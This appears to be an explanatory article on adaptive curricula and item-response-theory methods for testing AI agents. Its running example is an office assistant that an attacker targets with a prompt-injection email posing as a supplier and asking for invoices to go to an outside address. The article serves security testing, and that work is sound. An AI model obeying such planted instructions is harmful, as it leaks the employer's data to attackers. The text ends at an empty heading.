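# Adaptive curricula for testing AI agents against increasingly difficult adversaries

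## Fixed test suites and tests that respond to the agent

An adaptive evaluation tests an AI system and uses the results so far to choose what the system faces next. When the system succeeds, the next situation is harder and has a stronger adversary. Most AI tests are static evaluations, in which researchers write a set of problems once, run every new model on it and publish the scores. Such a set, usually called a benchmark, works well until models solve nearly all of the problems.

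Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, on 11 July 2025. Fourteen months later it declared the tier saturated, meaning that the leading models now score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini a few days later, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six, or 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier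 model had solved.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026, so the launch score is for a set of 50 problems and the 97.6% is for a set of 43. Some of the rise will have come from these changes, because a model can hardly score on a problem with a wrong answer key. Even so, the test has little room left to distinguish the top models. Two of the 43 problems are public, and 97.6% is 40 of the remaining 41. Claude Fable 5 solved 37 (90.2%), and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100%. Only four problems separate these three models, and a model stronger than GPT-6.1 Sol could only tie with it.

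Epoch's next fixed test was instead too hard to separate most of the models tested. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems that no mathematician had solved. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose Tier 4 scores still differed. Anyone writing a fixed suite has to guess how capable models will be when they take it, and the useful range between too easy and too hard can be narrow. An adaptive evaluation is meant to find that range during the test.

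### Agent, scenario and adversary

An AI agent is a system that reads something, acts, reads the result and acts again. For example, an agent working as an office assistant might have access to an employee's mail, calendar and files. The employee asks it to summarise the morning's messages and book a meeting that one of them proposes. Most of the messages come from colleagues and customers, but one was written by an attacker.

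The agent under test includes both the language model and the software around it. That software can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar game-like environments when the software let it carry forward notes it chose, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

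A scenario is one complete test situation: a task, a starting state, any other actors and a scoring rule. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the usual formal version, a partially observable Markov decision process, written ⟨S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ⟩. For the office assistant, S is the set of possible states of the mailbox, calendar and files, and A is the set of actions open to the assistant, such as opening or sending a message. P gives the probability of each next state after an action. R is the reward, here the scoring rule. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O gives the probability of each one. γ discounts later rewards and matters mainly in training. The agent is a policy, π, which assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far.

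The attacker can exploit the gap between S and Ω. The state includes who really wrote a message, but the assistant sees only the text and the claimed sender. Suppose the attacker poses as a supplier and writes that all recent invoices should go to a new outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent will read while it works. The attacker is the scenario's adversary, a term for whatever works to make the agent fail. An opposing player in a game is also an adversary, and so is a program that designs hostile surroundings. If failure here means that an invoice leaves the company, the attack success rate is the share of adversarial trials in which one does. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers rarely test agents against this kind of manipulation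 through outside data.

### The adaptive loop

An adaptive evaluation of the assistant repeats six steps.

1. Generate a scenario. A program or a language model, the generator, produces a mailbox, a task and an attacker's message, or draws them from a stock.
2. Check that the scenario is valid. The task must be possible, and the attacker's request must be one that the employee would really refuse. Li and colleagues find established methods for checking that a generated environment is correct, and much less work on checking its diversity, complexity or realism. Even correctness is hard: expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, and Epoch's 2026 update still had to deal with errors in 42% of its problems.
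3. Run the agent, preferably more than once. Two runs of GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 each solved six problems, but not the same six; together they solved eight.
4. Score the run. The verifier, which may be code or another model, looks for invoices in the outgoing mail and for the meeting in the calendar.
5. Choose what comes next. If the assistant ignored the false supplier, the next message might quote a real order number or arrive as a reply in an old thread. If the assistant sent the invoices, a cruder message would help to find the point at which it starts to resist.
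6. Store the scenario, the full run and the score. The next choice depends on them, and so does anyone who later wants to know how the test arrived where it did.

Everything on the testing side of this loop, from generator and adversary to selection rule and verifier, makes up the evaluator.

An adaptive evaluation differs from a static one in step five. Let s₁, s₂, … be the scenarios and y₁, y₂, … their results. An adaptive evaluator draws the next scenario from a distribution q(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, y₁, …, sₜ, yₜ). In a static evaluation, q does not depend on the results, so the evaluator could list every scenario before the agent starts, even if the order is random.

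### Methods that come from training

Most of the methods for step five come from work on training agents, mainly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more.

Curriculum learning means putting training material in a useful order, usually from easy to hard. Li and colleagues explain that training on material far beyond the agent's level tends to become unstable, while training on easy material soon stops improving the agent. Someone training the office assistant would start with crude attack messages and introduce subtle ones later.

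Nobody writes that order down in an autocurriculum. Suppose the trainer also trains an attacker and rewards it whenever the assistant leaks an invoice. Once the assistant ignores crude messages, they no longer earn the attacker a reward. The attacker's training then favours subtler messages, which the assistant must learn to resist.

Self-play means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. A chess program that plays itself always has an opponent of about its own strength. Unlike two chess players, the office assistant and its attacker have different tasks, reading mail and attacking a mail reader, but a trainer can still use the same model in both roles.

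Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, built a curriculum of this kind for a program that defends a simulated computer network. They could vary the number of machines, the number already compromised at the start, how far the attacker strayed from its known pattern, and how long the defender had to hold out. They also wrote 43 goals. The easiest is to react in some way to an active attacker, and the hardest is to trick the attacker into declaring victory over a decoy, with few actions and little disruption for ordinary users. The reward was ½e^(−x²), where x measures problems such as unnecessary actions and disrupted service, plus another ½ if the defender met its goal. Difficulty went up when the defender's mean score reached a set level and down when it fell below that level.

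Training on several versions of one goal, in order of increasing difficulty, raised average reward by 26% over training on the hardest version alone. The defender reached an average reward of 0.75 when it trained on all the goals in roughly ascending order, but failed to progress when the order was reversed. Defenders that at first met only an inactive attacker learned habits that failed against ordinary attackers, and then cycled between promotion and demotion. Molina-Markham and colleagues offer these as practical findings and report no margin of error, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact figures.

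All of this is meant to improve the agent. A test is meant to measure how good the agent already is, so the agent should stay the same throughout. This changes how the next scenario is chosen. A trainer lowers the difficulty where the agent keeps failing, because the agent learns little there. A tester looking for weaknesses may keep testing there, while one measuring ability will pick the scenario whose result should most reduce uncertainty about that ability.

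Average reward also becomes a poor guide to an agent's ability when task difficulty changes. Molina-Markham and colleagues tried a strategy that changed tasks in small steps without regard to difficulty. It earned a higher average reward than their difficulty-driven curriculum, but its defender mastered easier tasks. For the final comparison, they returned to fixed tasks, using 100 episodes on a network of 200 machines, with the same probabilities governing the attacker's behaviour for every defender.

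### What "dynamic" can mean

People who call a benchmark dynamic may have any of three practices in mind.

A refreshed question set is a test whose questions are replaced periodically. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare it to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's shopping does. They model it on fuzzing competitions, in which programs hunt for bugs by feeding software unusual inputs, with new challenges every few months. Refreshing the questions keeps the test current and makes it harder for answers to leak into training data. But the questions change on a schedule, and within a round every agent gets the same ones regardless of its earlier answers, so each round is a static evaluation.

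Adaptive selection from a fixed pool responds to the agent. Computerised school and admissions exams work this way. All the questions exist beforehand, and a right answer leads to a harder question. A tester with 500 prebuilt mailboxes of known difficulty might need to run only a few dozen on any one assistant. But the test can't get harder than the hardest mailbox in the pool. Adaptive selection would have let testers run fewer FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, but the tier would still have saturated.

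Generating new scenarios can go past that limit. For example, a language model can read how the assistant turned down the last message and write another. But each new scenario needs its own validity check, and nobody knows beforehand how other agents would do on it. Abdelnabi and colleagues imagine agents that find flaws in current software and turn them into tasks for other agents, so that the tasks get harder as the agents improve. They also warn that this could become circular if the two agents share the same biases. Generating scenarios isn't enough to make a test adaptive, since a program that fills in mailbox templates at random also produces new scenarios, but without using the agent's results.

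The subject has no settled name. Molina-Markham and colleagues write about dynamic task selection and open-ended learning, Li and colleagues about difficulty-driven environment evolution, and Abdelnabi and colleagues about dynamic and generative benchmarks. Psychologists had adaptive testing well before language models existed, and security specialists call it red teaming when they attack a system to test it. Anyone building an adaptive evaluation has to combine these literatures, drawing mostly on psychology for the theory of measurement, on reinforcement learning for curricula and self-play, and on security for the attackers.

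### What fixed suites do well

A fixed suite allows direct comparison when every model is tested under the same conditions. FrontierMath Erdős gives every model the same 68 problems and one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, and Epoch publishes the code. Epoch also gave GPT-6 Astra extra attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which raised the total number of problems it solved from two to five. The official score stayed at 3% because the extra attempts didn't follow the protocol used for the other models.

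Fixed suites also take little work to reuse. Mathematicians spent weeks on a single Tier 4 problem, but that work doesn't have to be repeated for each model tested. Grading takes little work because the model submits a short program that returns its answer. An adaptive evaluator that writes new scenarios has to generate and check them again for each agent.

Fixed test suites are also easier to repair than adaptive ones. When Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, it regraded stored answers to one and reran the other only on models that had scored above 10%, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In an adaptive evaluation, a wrong grade also changes which scenarios come next, so correcting the grade afterwards does not recover the test the agent should have had. Leaked answers are easier to handle in a fixed suite too. If solutions to some Erdős problems reach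 a model's training data, Epoch can drop those problems and compare all the models on the rest.

For the office assistant, a fixed suite of 200 mailboxes is useful to run after every software update, because a drop in the score points to the update. It is a weaker guide to what an attacker could do, because it contains only messages that somebody thought of beforehand, and a real attacker whose first message fails will write another. Security researchers have relied on old tests for too long before. Abdelnabi and colleagues recall that intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s were obsolete within two years but remained in wide use for more than a decade. They suggest running a stable set of tasks alongside a live set drawn from newly disclosed vulnerabilities and current hacking competitions, because live test results can't be compared across time or between agents.

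## Difficulty and how much a test result tells us

An evaluator has to know which messages are harder before sending the office assistant a harder one. The share of agents that fail is not enough to tell, because it also depends on which agents were tested. Suppose three weak assistants try mailbox A, three strong ones try mailbox B, and two out of three fail each time. B is probably the harder mailbox, although the failure rates are equal. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, reject raw failure rates for this reason and argue that difficulty should also depend on how capable the failing models are. Accounting for capability matters most in an adaptive evaluation, because different agents face different scenarios.

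Item response theory avoids the problem by estimating the agents' abilities and the scenarios' difficulties together, from a table of which agents passed which scenarios. Psychometricians developed it for exams from the 1950s onwards, and "item" is their word for a question. A scenario's difficulty is the ability at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing it. The scale has no natural zero or unit. Both depend on the agents whose results were used in the fit, so a difficulty of 1 estimated from 2023's agents is not equivalent to a difficulty of 1 estimated from this year's.

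Anything that makes agents fail affects the difficulty estimate. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) lists feasibility, strict grading, familiarity and noise as factors. If the calendar has no free slot for the meeting, every assistant fails and the mailbox looks extremely hard. The pass-fail table would look the same for a mailbox with a very skilled attacker, which is one reason to check validity before running anything.

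### Hours, labels and steps

Estimating difficulty takes many runs, so testers often use a substitute, the best known being how long a task takes humans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a "time horizon" for each system, which is how long humans take on the software tasks that the system solves half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

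Outside software engineering, the time a task takes people is a weaker guide to how hard it is for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in ordinary computer programs and estimates how long each would take a skilled user. Of the tasks that were hard for people by this measure, 76.3% were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the easy ones. A tester who ordered scenarios by the human estimates would put many of them in the wrong place.

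Labels written in advance have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves a task if its patch passes the project's hidden tests. Human annotators labeled each task with an estimate of how long the fix would take. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared those estimates with the results of the ten best agents. None of the 285 tasks that all ten solved was labeled above four hours, but 14% of the 51 tasks that none of them solved were labeled under 15 minutes.

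The number of steps an agent takes is an even worse guide to difficulty, since it also depends on how the agent works. *Into the Unknown* (2026) covers nine agents that each attempted research problems drawn from 15 papers. Within a single agent's results, neither running time nor step count had a meaningful association with the pass rate, though 15 papers are too few to rule out a modest one. All of these substitutes are useful for a first guess at the difficulty of a scenario that no agent has tried, but results should replace that guess once they are available.

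### The two-parameter logistic model

The usual way to link ability and difficulty is the two-parameter logistic model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the agent passes the scenario. θ (theta) is the agent's ability and b is the scenario's difficulty, on the same scale. When θ = b, the exponent is zero and P is 0.5. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises with ability around this point. An agent one unit above the difficulty passes 82% of the time when a = 1.5 and 62% of the time when a = 0.5. A low a means that something other than ability, such as luck or a faulty answer key, largely decides the result. The simpler Rasch model, or one-parameter model, gives every scenario the same a.

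How much does one result tell the tester about θ? Write y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of the result is

ℓ = y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P).

The slope of P with respect to θ is aP(1 − P). Differentiating ℓ and cancelling terms leaves

dℓ/dθ = a(y − P).

This is the pull that the result exerts on the ability estimate, and it grows with the surprise. If a = 1.5 and P = 0.95, a pass pulls the estimate up by only 0.075, while a failure pulls it down by 1.425. But failures will be rare. Fisher information, the standard measure of what to expect from a result, is the average of the squared pull. Since the average of (y − P)² is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, P(1 − P), the information is

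I = a²P(1 − P).

The information from a scenario, I, is greatest at P = 0.5 and falls towards zero as the result becomes predictable. Information adds up over scenarios, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√(ΣI). *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses this formula to decide when a test can end.

If a = 1.5, a scenario that the agent passes half the time provides 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56 units of information, and one that it passes 95% of the time provides 2.25 × 0.0475 = 0.11. Forty scenarios with a 50% pass rate give a standard error of about 0.21, while forty with a 95% pass rate give 0.48. The tester would need about 211 of the easier scenarios to reach 0.21.

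The best-fitting θ is the one at which the pulls cancel out, so on a given set of scenarios it depends on the sum of a over the scenarios passed. Two assistants that each pass 70 of 100 mailboxes can therefore get different ability estimates if one failed mostly on mailboxes with low discrimination. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, warns that people who read ability as a kind of accuracy will misinterpret such results.

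### Computerised adaptive testing

Computerised adaptive testing uses the information formula to pick each question. Suppose a tester has 500 mailboxes of known difficulty, all with a = 1.5, and office assistants' abilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The tester knows nothing yet about this assistant, so the starting estimate is 0. Some designs begin differently. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns medical questions, draws the first item at random, and *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) starts with a short pilot that spans the range of difficulty.

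Next the tester picks the unused mailbox that would give the most information at the current estimate. When every a is equal, this is the mailbox with difficulty closest to 0. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) instead picks at random among the five most informative items, so that the same few don't appear in every test.

The assistant passes. Combining this result with the starting distribution raises the most probable ability to 0.49, so the next mailbox has about that difficulty. This time the assistant sends the invoices, and the estimate drops to 0.13. The estimate changes less with each test as results accumulate.

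The test stops when the standard error falls below a preset limit or when it reaches a maximum length. For a limit of 0.3, the tester needs at least 18 well-matched mailboxes, or 95 mailboxes that the assistant passes 95% of the time.

Every agent in such a test ends up passing about half of its scenarios, whatever its ability, so the pass rate gives almost no information about ability and the tester has to report θ instead. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests, cautions that adaptively chosen subsets may no longer represent the full benchmark without a suitable correction. The ability scale provides that correction if the scenario difficulties are accurate. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical review, says that estimating ability from only some of the items requires accurate item parameters.

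### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough trial of this method on language models, reported in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted a two-parameter model to each of six question-and-answer benchmarks, including the general-knowledge test MMLU and the commonsense test HellaSwag, using the published results of 102 language models. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each during training, which gave 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark.

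Fluid Benchmarking reports estimated ability instead of accuracy, and it chooses items adaptively. To separate the effects of these two changes, Hofmann and colleagues also tested two methods that chose items at random, one scoring by accuracy and the other by estimated ability. They measured how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another test of the same capability, how much the score varied between neighbouring checkpoints, and how steadily it rose over training.

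| Measure | Items | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation between checkpoints (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Steadiness of the rise (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

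With 500 items, choosing items adaptively hardly improves the prediction of rank, and most of the gain in that prediction comes from the ability scale. But adaptive choice still halves the variation between checkpoints. Comparisons with earlier short tests show a similar pattern. The metabench subset, a fixed selection of about 143 items per benchmark that also uses item response theory, predicted rank almost as well as Fluid Benchmarking did with the same number of items (8.7 against 8.6, where lower is better), but its scores varied more than three times as much.

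Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions, because these tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. When Hofmann and colleagues tested one model on HellaSwag until the standard error was low enough, the test took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

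These models had at most 65 billion parameters and answered fixed questions without an adversary. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) tested adaptive task selection on agents by replaying the results of 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. Ability estimates from 25 adaptively chosen tasks correlated 0.98 with estimates from all 500, compared with 0.95 for 25 random tasks. With ten tasks, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.88. Adaptive selection was modestly better than random selection, and the correlations were high partly because the runs' success rates varied widely, from 0.4% to 79.2%. The 25 adaptive tasks predicted an agent's overall success rate to within 3.2 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to place a new agent roughly but not to rank the best ones, because the top thirty entries on the same benchmark were all within 8.8 points of each other (Liu et al.).

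### Floors, ceilings and harder tests

When agents pass nearly every scenario in a test (its ceiling) or fail nearly every one (its floor), P(1 − P) is close to zero, so the test carries little information about those agents however many scenarios it contains. Liu and colleagues found that the whole of SWE-bench Verified carried 278 units of information about an agent of median ability and 118 about one in the top ten. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could contribute to a comparison among them.

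Making a test harder can move agents from the ceiling, where nearly all pass, to the floor, where nearly all fail. Suppose two assistants with abilities 0 and 0.5 are tested on 100 mailboxes, each with discrimination a = 1.5. If the difficulty is 0.25, the assistants should pass about 41 and 59. If it is 3, they should pass about one and two, and chance will often reverse their order. Four of the first five models tested on Epoch's 68 unsolved Erdős problems were at the floor. Hofmann and colleagues found something similar with MAGI, a hard selection of 1,848 questions. Scores on MAGI rose less steadily during training than scores on the same number of adaptively chosen items (0.64 against 0.77). The models were small and often only partly trained, so many of the questions were probably too hard for them.

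A test may not separate the strongest agents even if it has many tasks that are hard for them. *CWE-bench* (2026) covers 250 tasks in defensive computer security and places task difficulty and agent ability on one Rasch scale. Sixty-six tasks lie above the strongest agent's ability, so it should solve each of them less than half the time. Yet the margins of error overlap for the top four agents (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder). These agents may be about equally good, or the test may have too few tasks of the right kind to tell them apart.

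Removing the easy tasks doesn't help separate the top agents either. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty agents on the 209 tasks that at least one but not all of the top twenty had solved, the gap between first and last grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. Still, none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed by a statistically significant amount, just as before, because a paired comparison already ignores tasks on which both agents did the same. They estimate that a typical pair of neighbours near the top would need about 26,000 more tasks of the present kind to show a significant difference. A much smaller set could be enough if the two agents had different results on a sizeable share of the tasks and one of them did better on most of those.

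A pool can also lack items in the middle of its difficulty range. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks and found that eight had a gap covering at least a tenth of the range. They proved that an improvement confined to such a gap can go undetected however often the tester repeats the items. This is a worst case, because the proof allows ability to improve at one level of difficulty and nowhere else, which the logistic model rules out. Still, when an adaptive test calls for an item in the gap, the tester has to use a less informative one from the edge or write a new one.

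### Rare failures

An even chance of passing may be the wrong target for a safety test. Suppose the company wants evidence that the assistant sends invoices to attackers less than once in 1,000 attacks. By the end of an adaptive ability test, the assistant has failed about half the scenarios, which were all chosen because they were hard for it. This gives a good estimate of its ability but doesn't show whether its failure rate across attacks is below one in 1,000.

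The direct way is to run the assistant on attacks like those it will meet and count. If it failed exactly once in 1,000 attacks on average, the chance of n runs without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. To claim a lower failure rate with 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

So the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 if the test plan allows one. Forty clean runs are enough for a decent ability estimate at the right difficulty, but they rule out only failure rates above about 7%.

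If the tester estimated ability from 40 hard mailboxes and read the rare failure rate off the curve, the result would depend on the tail of a curve fitted near its middle. With a discrimination of a = 1.5, the predicted failure rate is one in 1,000 when ability exceeds difficulty by 4.6 units. But if the true discrimination is 1.2, the rate at the same distance is about one in 250. P in the two-parameter model also approaches 1 as ability rises, so the curve doesn't fit an assistant that fails once in 200 runs for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

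Item response theory is still useful in safety testing. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses it to shorten safety benchmarks, either by choosing items adaptively or by choosing one fixed subset with high total information about a group of models. This is a sensible way to approximate the score on the full benchmark. But items that nearly every model passes carry little information and are chosen last, so the shortened benchmark can miss rare failures, which by definition occur on items the model nearly always passes.

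The 3,000 runs also have to be independent draws from the attacks that matter. Replaying one mailbox 3,000 times shows only that this mailbox is safe. The one-in-1,000 rate applies to each attack, so an attacker who can send 1,000 independent messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Where agents and attackers break the model

The model puts every agent on a single line of ability. This is a fair approximation on SWE-bench Verified, where the stronger of two leading agents typically solves 93.5% of what the weaker one solves, compared with the 77.4% their scores alone would imply. But a single line can also hide a decline in one skill, which is what a tester most wants to see. Amber, one of the six models in the Fluid Benchmarking trial, got worse on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, during its training. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability across all six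 benchmarks, Amber's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the fit gave weight to the questions that followed the general trend. In the same way, an assistant that gets better at office work but easier to deceive could appear to be getting harder to deceive. Attackers may not fit on a single line at all, since adversary A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A.

Results must also be independent once ability and difficulty are known, but repeated runs of one agent on one task are not. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if METR's runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. If any two runs on the same mailbox correlate at 0.5, five runs give only as much information as about 1.7 independent ones, and a standard error that treats them as five independent runs is too small. If an assistant keeps notes from one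 mailbox to the next, its results on different mailboxes also become dependent, and its ability may change during the test.

Choosing mailboxes adaptively doesn't by itself violate independence, because the chance that an assistant of a given ability passes a given mailbox doesn't depend on how the tester chose it. But an adaptive attacker also rewrites the message based on what this assistant has just revealed. The new message may be very hard for this assistant and easy for all the others, in which case it has no single difficulty b.

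Finally, the pool must be calibrated, meaning that each item's difficulty and discrimination must be known before the test. Exam boards may try out new questions on as many as 1,000 people. AI testers have far fewer test takers, and Bulut cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that 30 are too few to recover item parameters well. Items that every calibration model failed all get about the same maximum difficulty, so a new model that beats the whole calibration group soon reaches items whose difficulties the scale can't distinguish. Calibration can also go out of date when questions leak, which an anchor set of unchanged scenarios helps detect.

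A newly written scenario has no difficulty estimate. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) points out that standard item response models can score only agents and tasks that already appear in the data. Sun and colleagues calibrate each new question by running it on models of known ability and fitting only its difficulty. For the office assistant, that means trying each new attack on a panel of other assistants before counting the result, which requires many more runs. If the attacker tailored the message to this assistant, the panel will mostly resist it, and the message will enter the pool rated as easy to resist.

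## Rules for choosing the next scenario

Researchers who train agents on computer-generated game levels also have to choose among scenarios with no difficulty estimate, because a program can produce billions of levels that nobody has tried. In their field, called unsupervised environment design, a developer specifies which features of a scenario can vary, such as the position of the walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the settings, usually based on how the agent is doing. Most of the selection rules need only the agent's success rate on each scenario, or the success rates of that agent and a second one.

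Let p be the agent's success rate on a scenario and r the best success rate that any agent could reach on it. The common rules are:

- Random sampling gives each of N scenarios the same probability, 1/N.
- The worst-case rule picks the scenario with the lowest p.
- The regret rule picks the scenario with the highest r − p.
- The learnability rule picks the scenario with the highest p(1 − p).
- A target band accepts any scenario whose p lies between two limits, such as 0.4 and 0.6.

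If a task gives graded rewards, the worst-case and regret rules use expected reward instead of success rates. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traced three of these rules to older theories of decision-making when probabilities are unknown. Random sampling follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the worst-case rule follows Wald's maximin, and the regret rule follows Savage's minimax regret.

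The rules can disagree completely. Suppose a tester has four mailboxes for the office assistant. Nobody knows r for a real mailbox, so the tester uses a stronger assistant as a reference.

| Mailbox | Assistant passes | Reference passes | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| C | 50% | 60% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| D | 95% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

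Mailbox A's calendar has no free slot for the meeting, so no assistant can pass, but the worst-case rule still picks it. The regret rule picks B, where the assistant does much worse than the reference. The learnability rule picks C, which is also the only mailbox in the 0.4 to 0.6 band. Only random sampling would reach D.

Learnability is the item information formula without the discrimination term, a², and omitting it can matter a lot. If the pass rates on B and C follow the logistic model, B has nearly nine times the discrimination of C, and one run on B gives about fifty times as much information about ability. Two assistants are far too few to estimate discrimination properly, but the scenario with a pass rate nearest 50% isn't necessarily the best one for measuring ability.

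### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues turned the regret rule into a training algorithm called PAIRED, which trains three agents together. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to improve. The antagonist plays the same scenarios and serves as the reference. The environment designer builds the scenarios, which were mazes in the main experiment.

1. The designer places the starting point, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
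2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. All three agents learn from the result. The designer and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

If a PAIRED designer walls in the goal, the antagonist and protagonist both score zero, so the regret (the difference between their scores) is zero and the designer earns no reward. Under the worst-case rule, the same maze would earn the designer the highest reward. To earn a reward under PAIRED, the designer has to build mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet solve reliably.

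The mazes also tend to start easy. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021), an introduction for general readers, explains that this is because most tasks give a higher reward for finishing sooner. A perfect antagonist therefore scores more on a short maze than on a long one, so a protagonist that fails both has more regret on the short one. Once the protagonist learns the short maze, the designer has to find a slightly harder one.

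Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. PAIRED agents solved 40% of attempts at Labyrinth and 18% at Maze. Agents trained with a worst-case designer solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. In a second experiment, the designer could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. After the researchers lifted the limit on how hard it could push, the worst-case designer drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED kept the task possible.

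The protection against impossible scenarios depends on the antagonist. A solvable maze that the antagonist can't solve also has an estimated regret of zero, so the designer gets no reward for building it. The estimate in step 3 is also biased, because it compares one agent's best attempt with the other's average. On mailbox C, a reference that passes 60% of attempts has a 99% chance of passing at least one in five, so the estimated regret would be about 0.49 instead of 0.10. Dennis and colleagues found that this comparison gave the designer a less noisy reward, but a tester should compare averages.

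### Prioritized Level Replay

PAIRED has to train a designer, which is slow. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) keeps the generator as it is and changes only which of its levels the agent replays. At the start of each episode, the algorithm either draws a new level or replays an old one. After the episode, it scores the level by the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its reward.

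Levels that the agent has mastered and levels far beyond its ability both get low scores, because the agent correctly predicts whether it will succeed. Prediction errors are largest on levels that the agent is just starting to solve, so the algorithm finds these levels without any measure of difficulty.

The probability of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_score(i) + ρ · P_stale(i).

P_score is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the level with the highest score has rank 1. P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the agent last played the level. This second term is necessary because the score dates from when the agent last played the level, and the agent has changed since. In the experiments, replay helped only when the formula used both terms.

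The temperature β controls how strongly the algorithm favours the highest-ranked levels. Jiang and colleagues used β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. At β = 0.1 the second-ranked level has 1/1,024 of the weight of the first, so with ρ = 0.1 about nine replays in ten go to the level with the highest current score.

Agents trained this way scored 28% higher on unseen Procgen levels than agents trained on levels sampled uniformly at random, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. In a maze environment, replay with 6,000 training levels did better than random sampling from all roughly four billion levels.

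Replay can't create new levels, and its original form had no guarantee like PAIRED's, which limits the agent's worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) combined the two methods. A PAIRED designer generates levels, and replay switches quickly among those with high regret. Later methods also make small random changes to high-scoring levels and keep the changed levels that score well.

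### Regret stagnation

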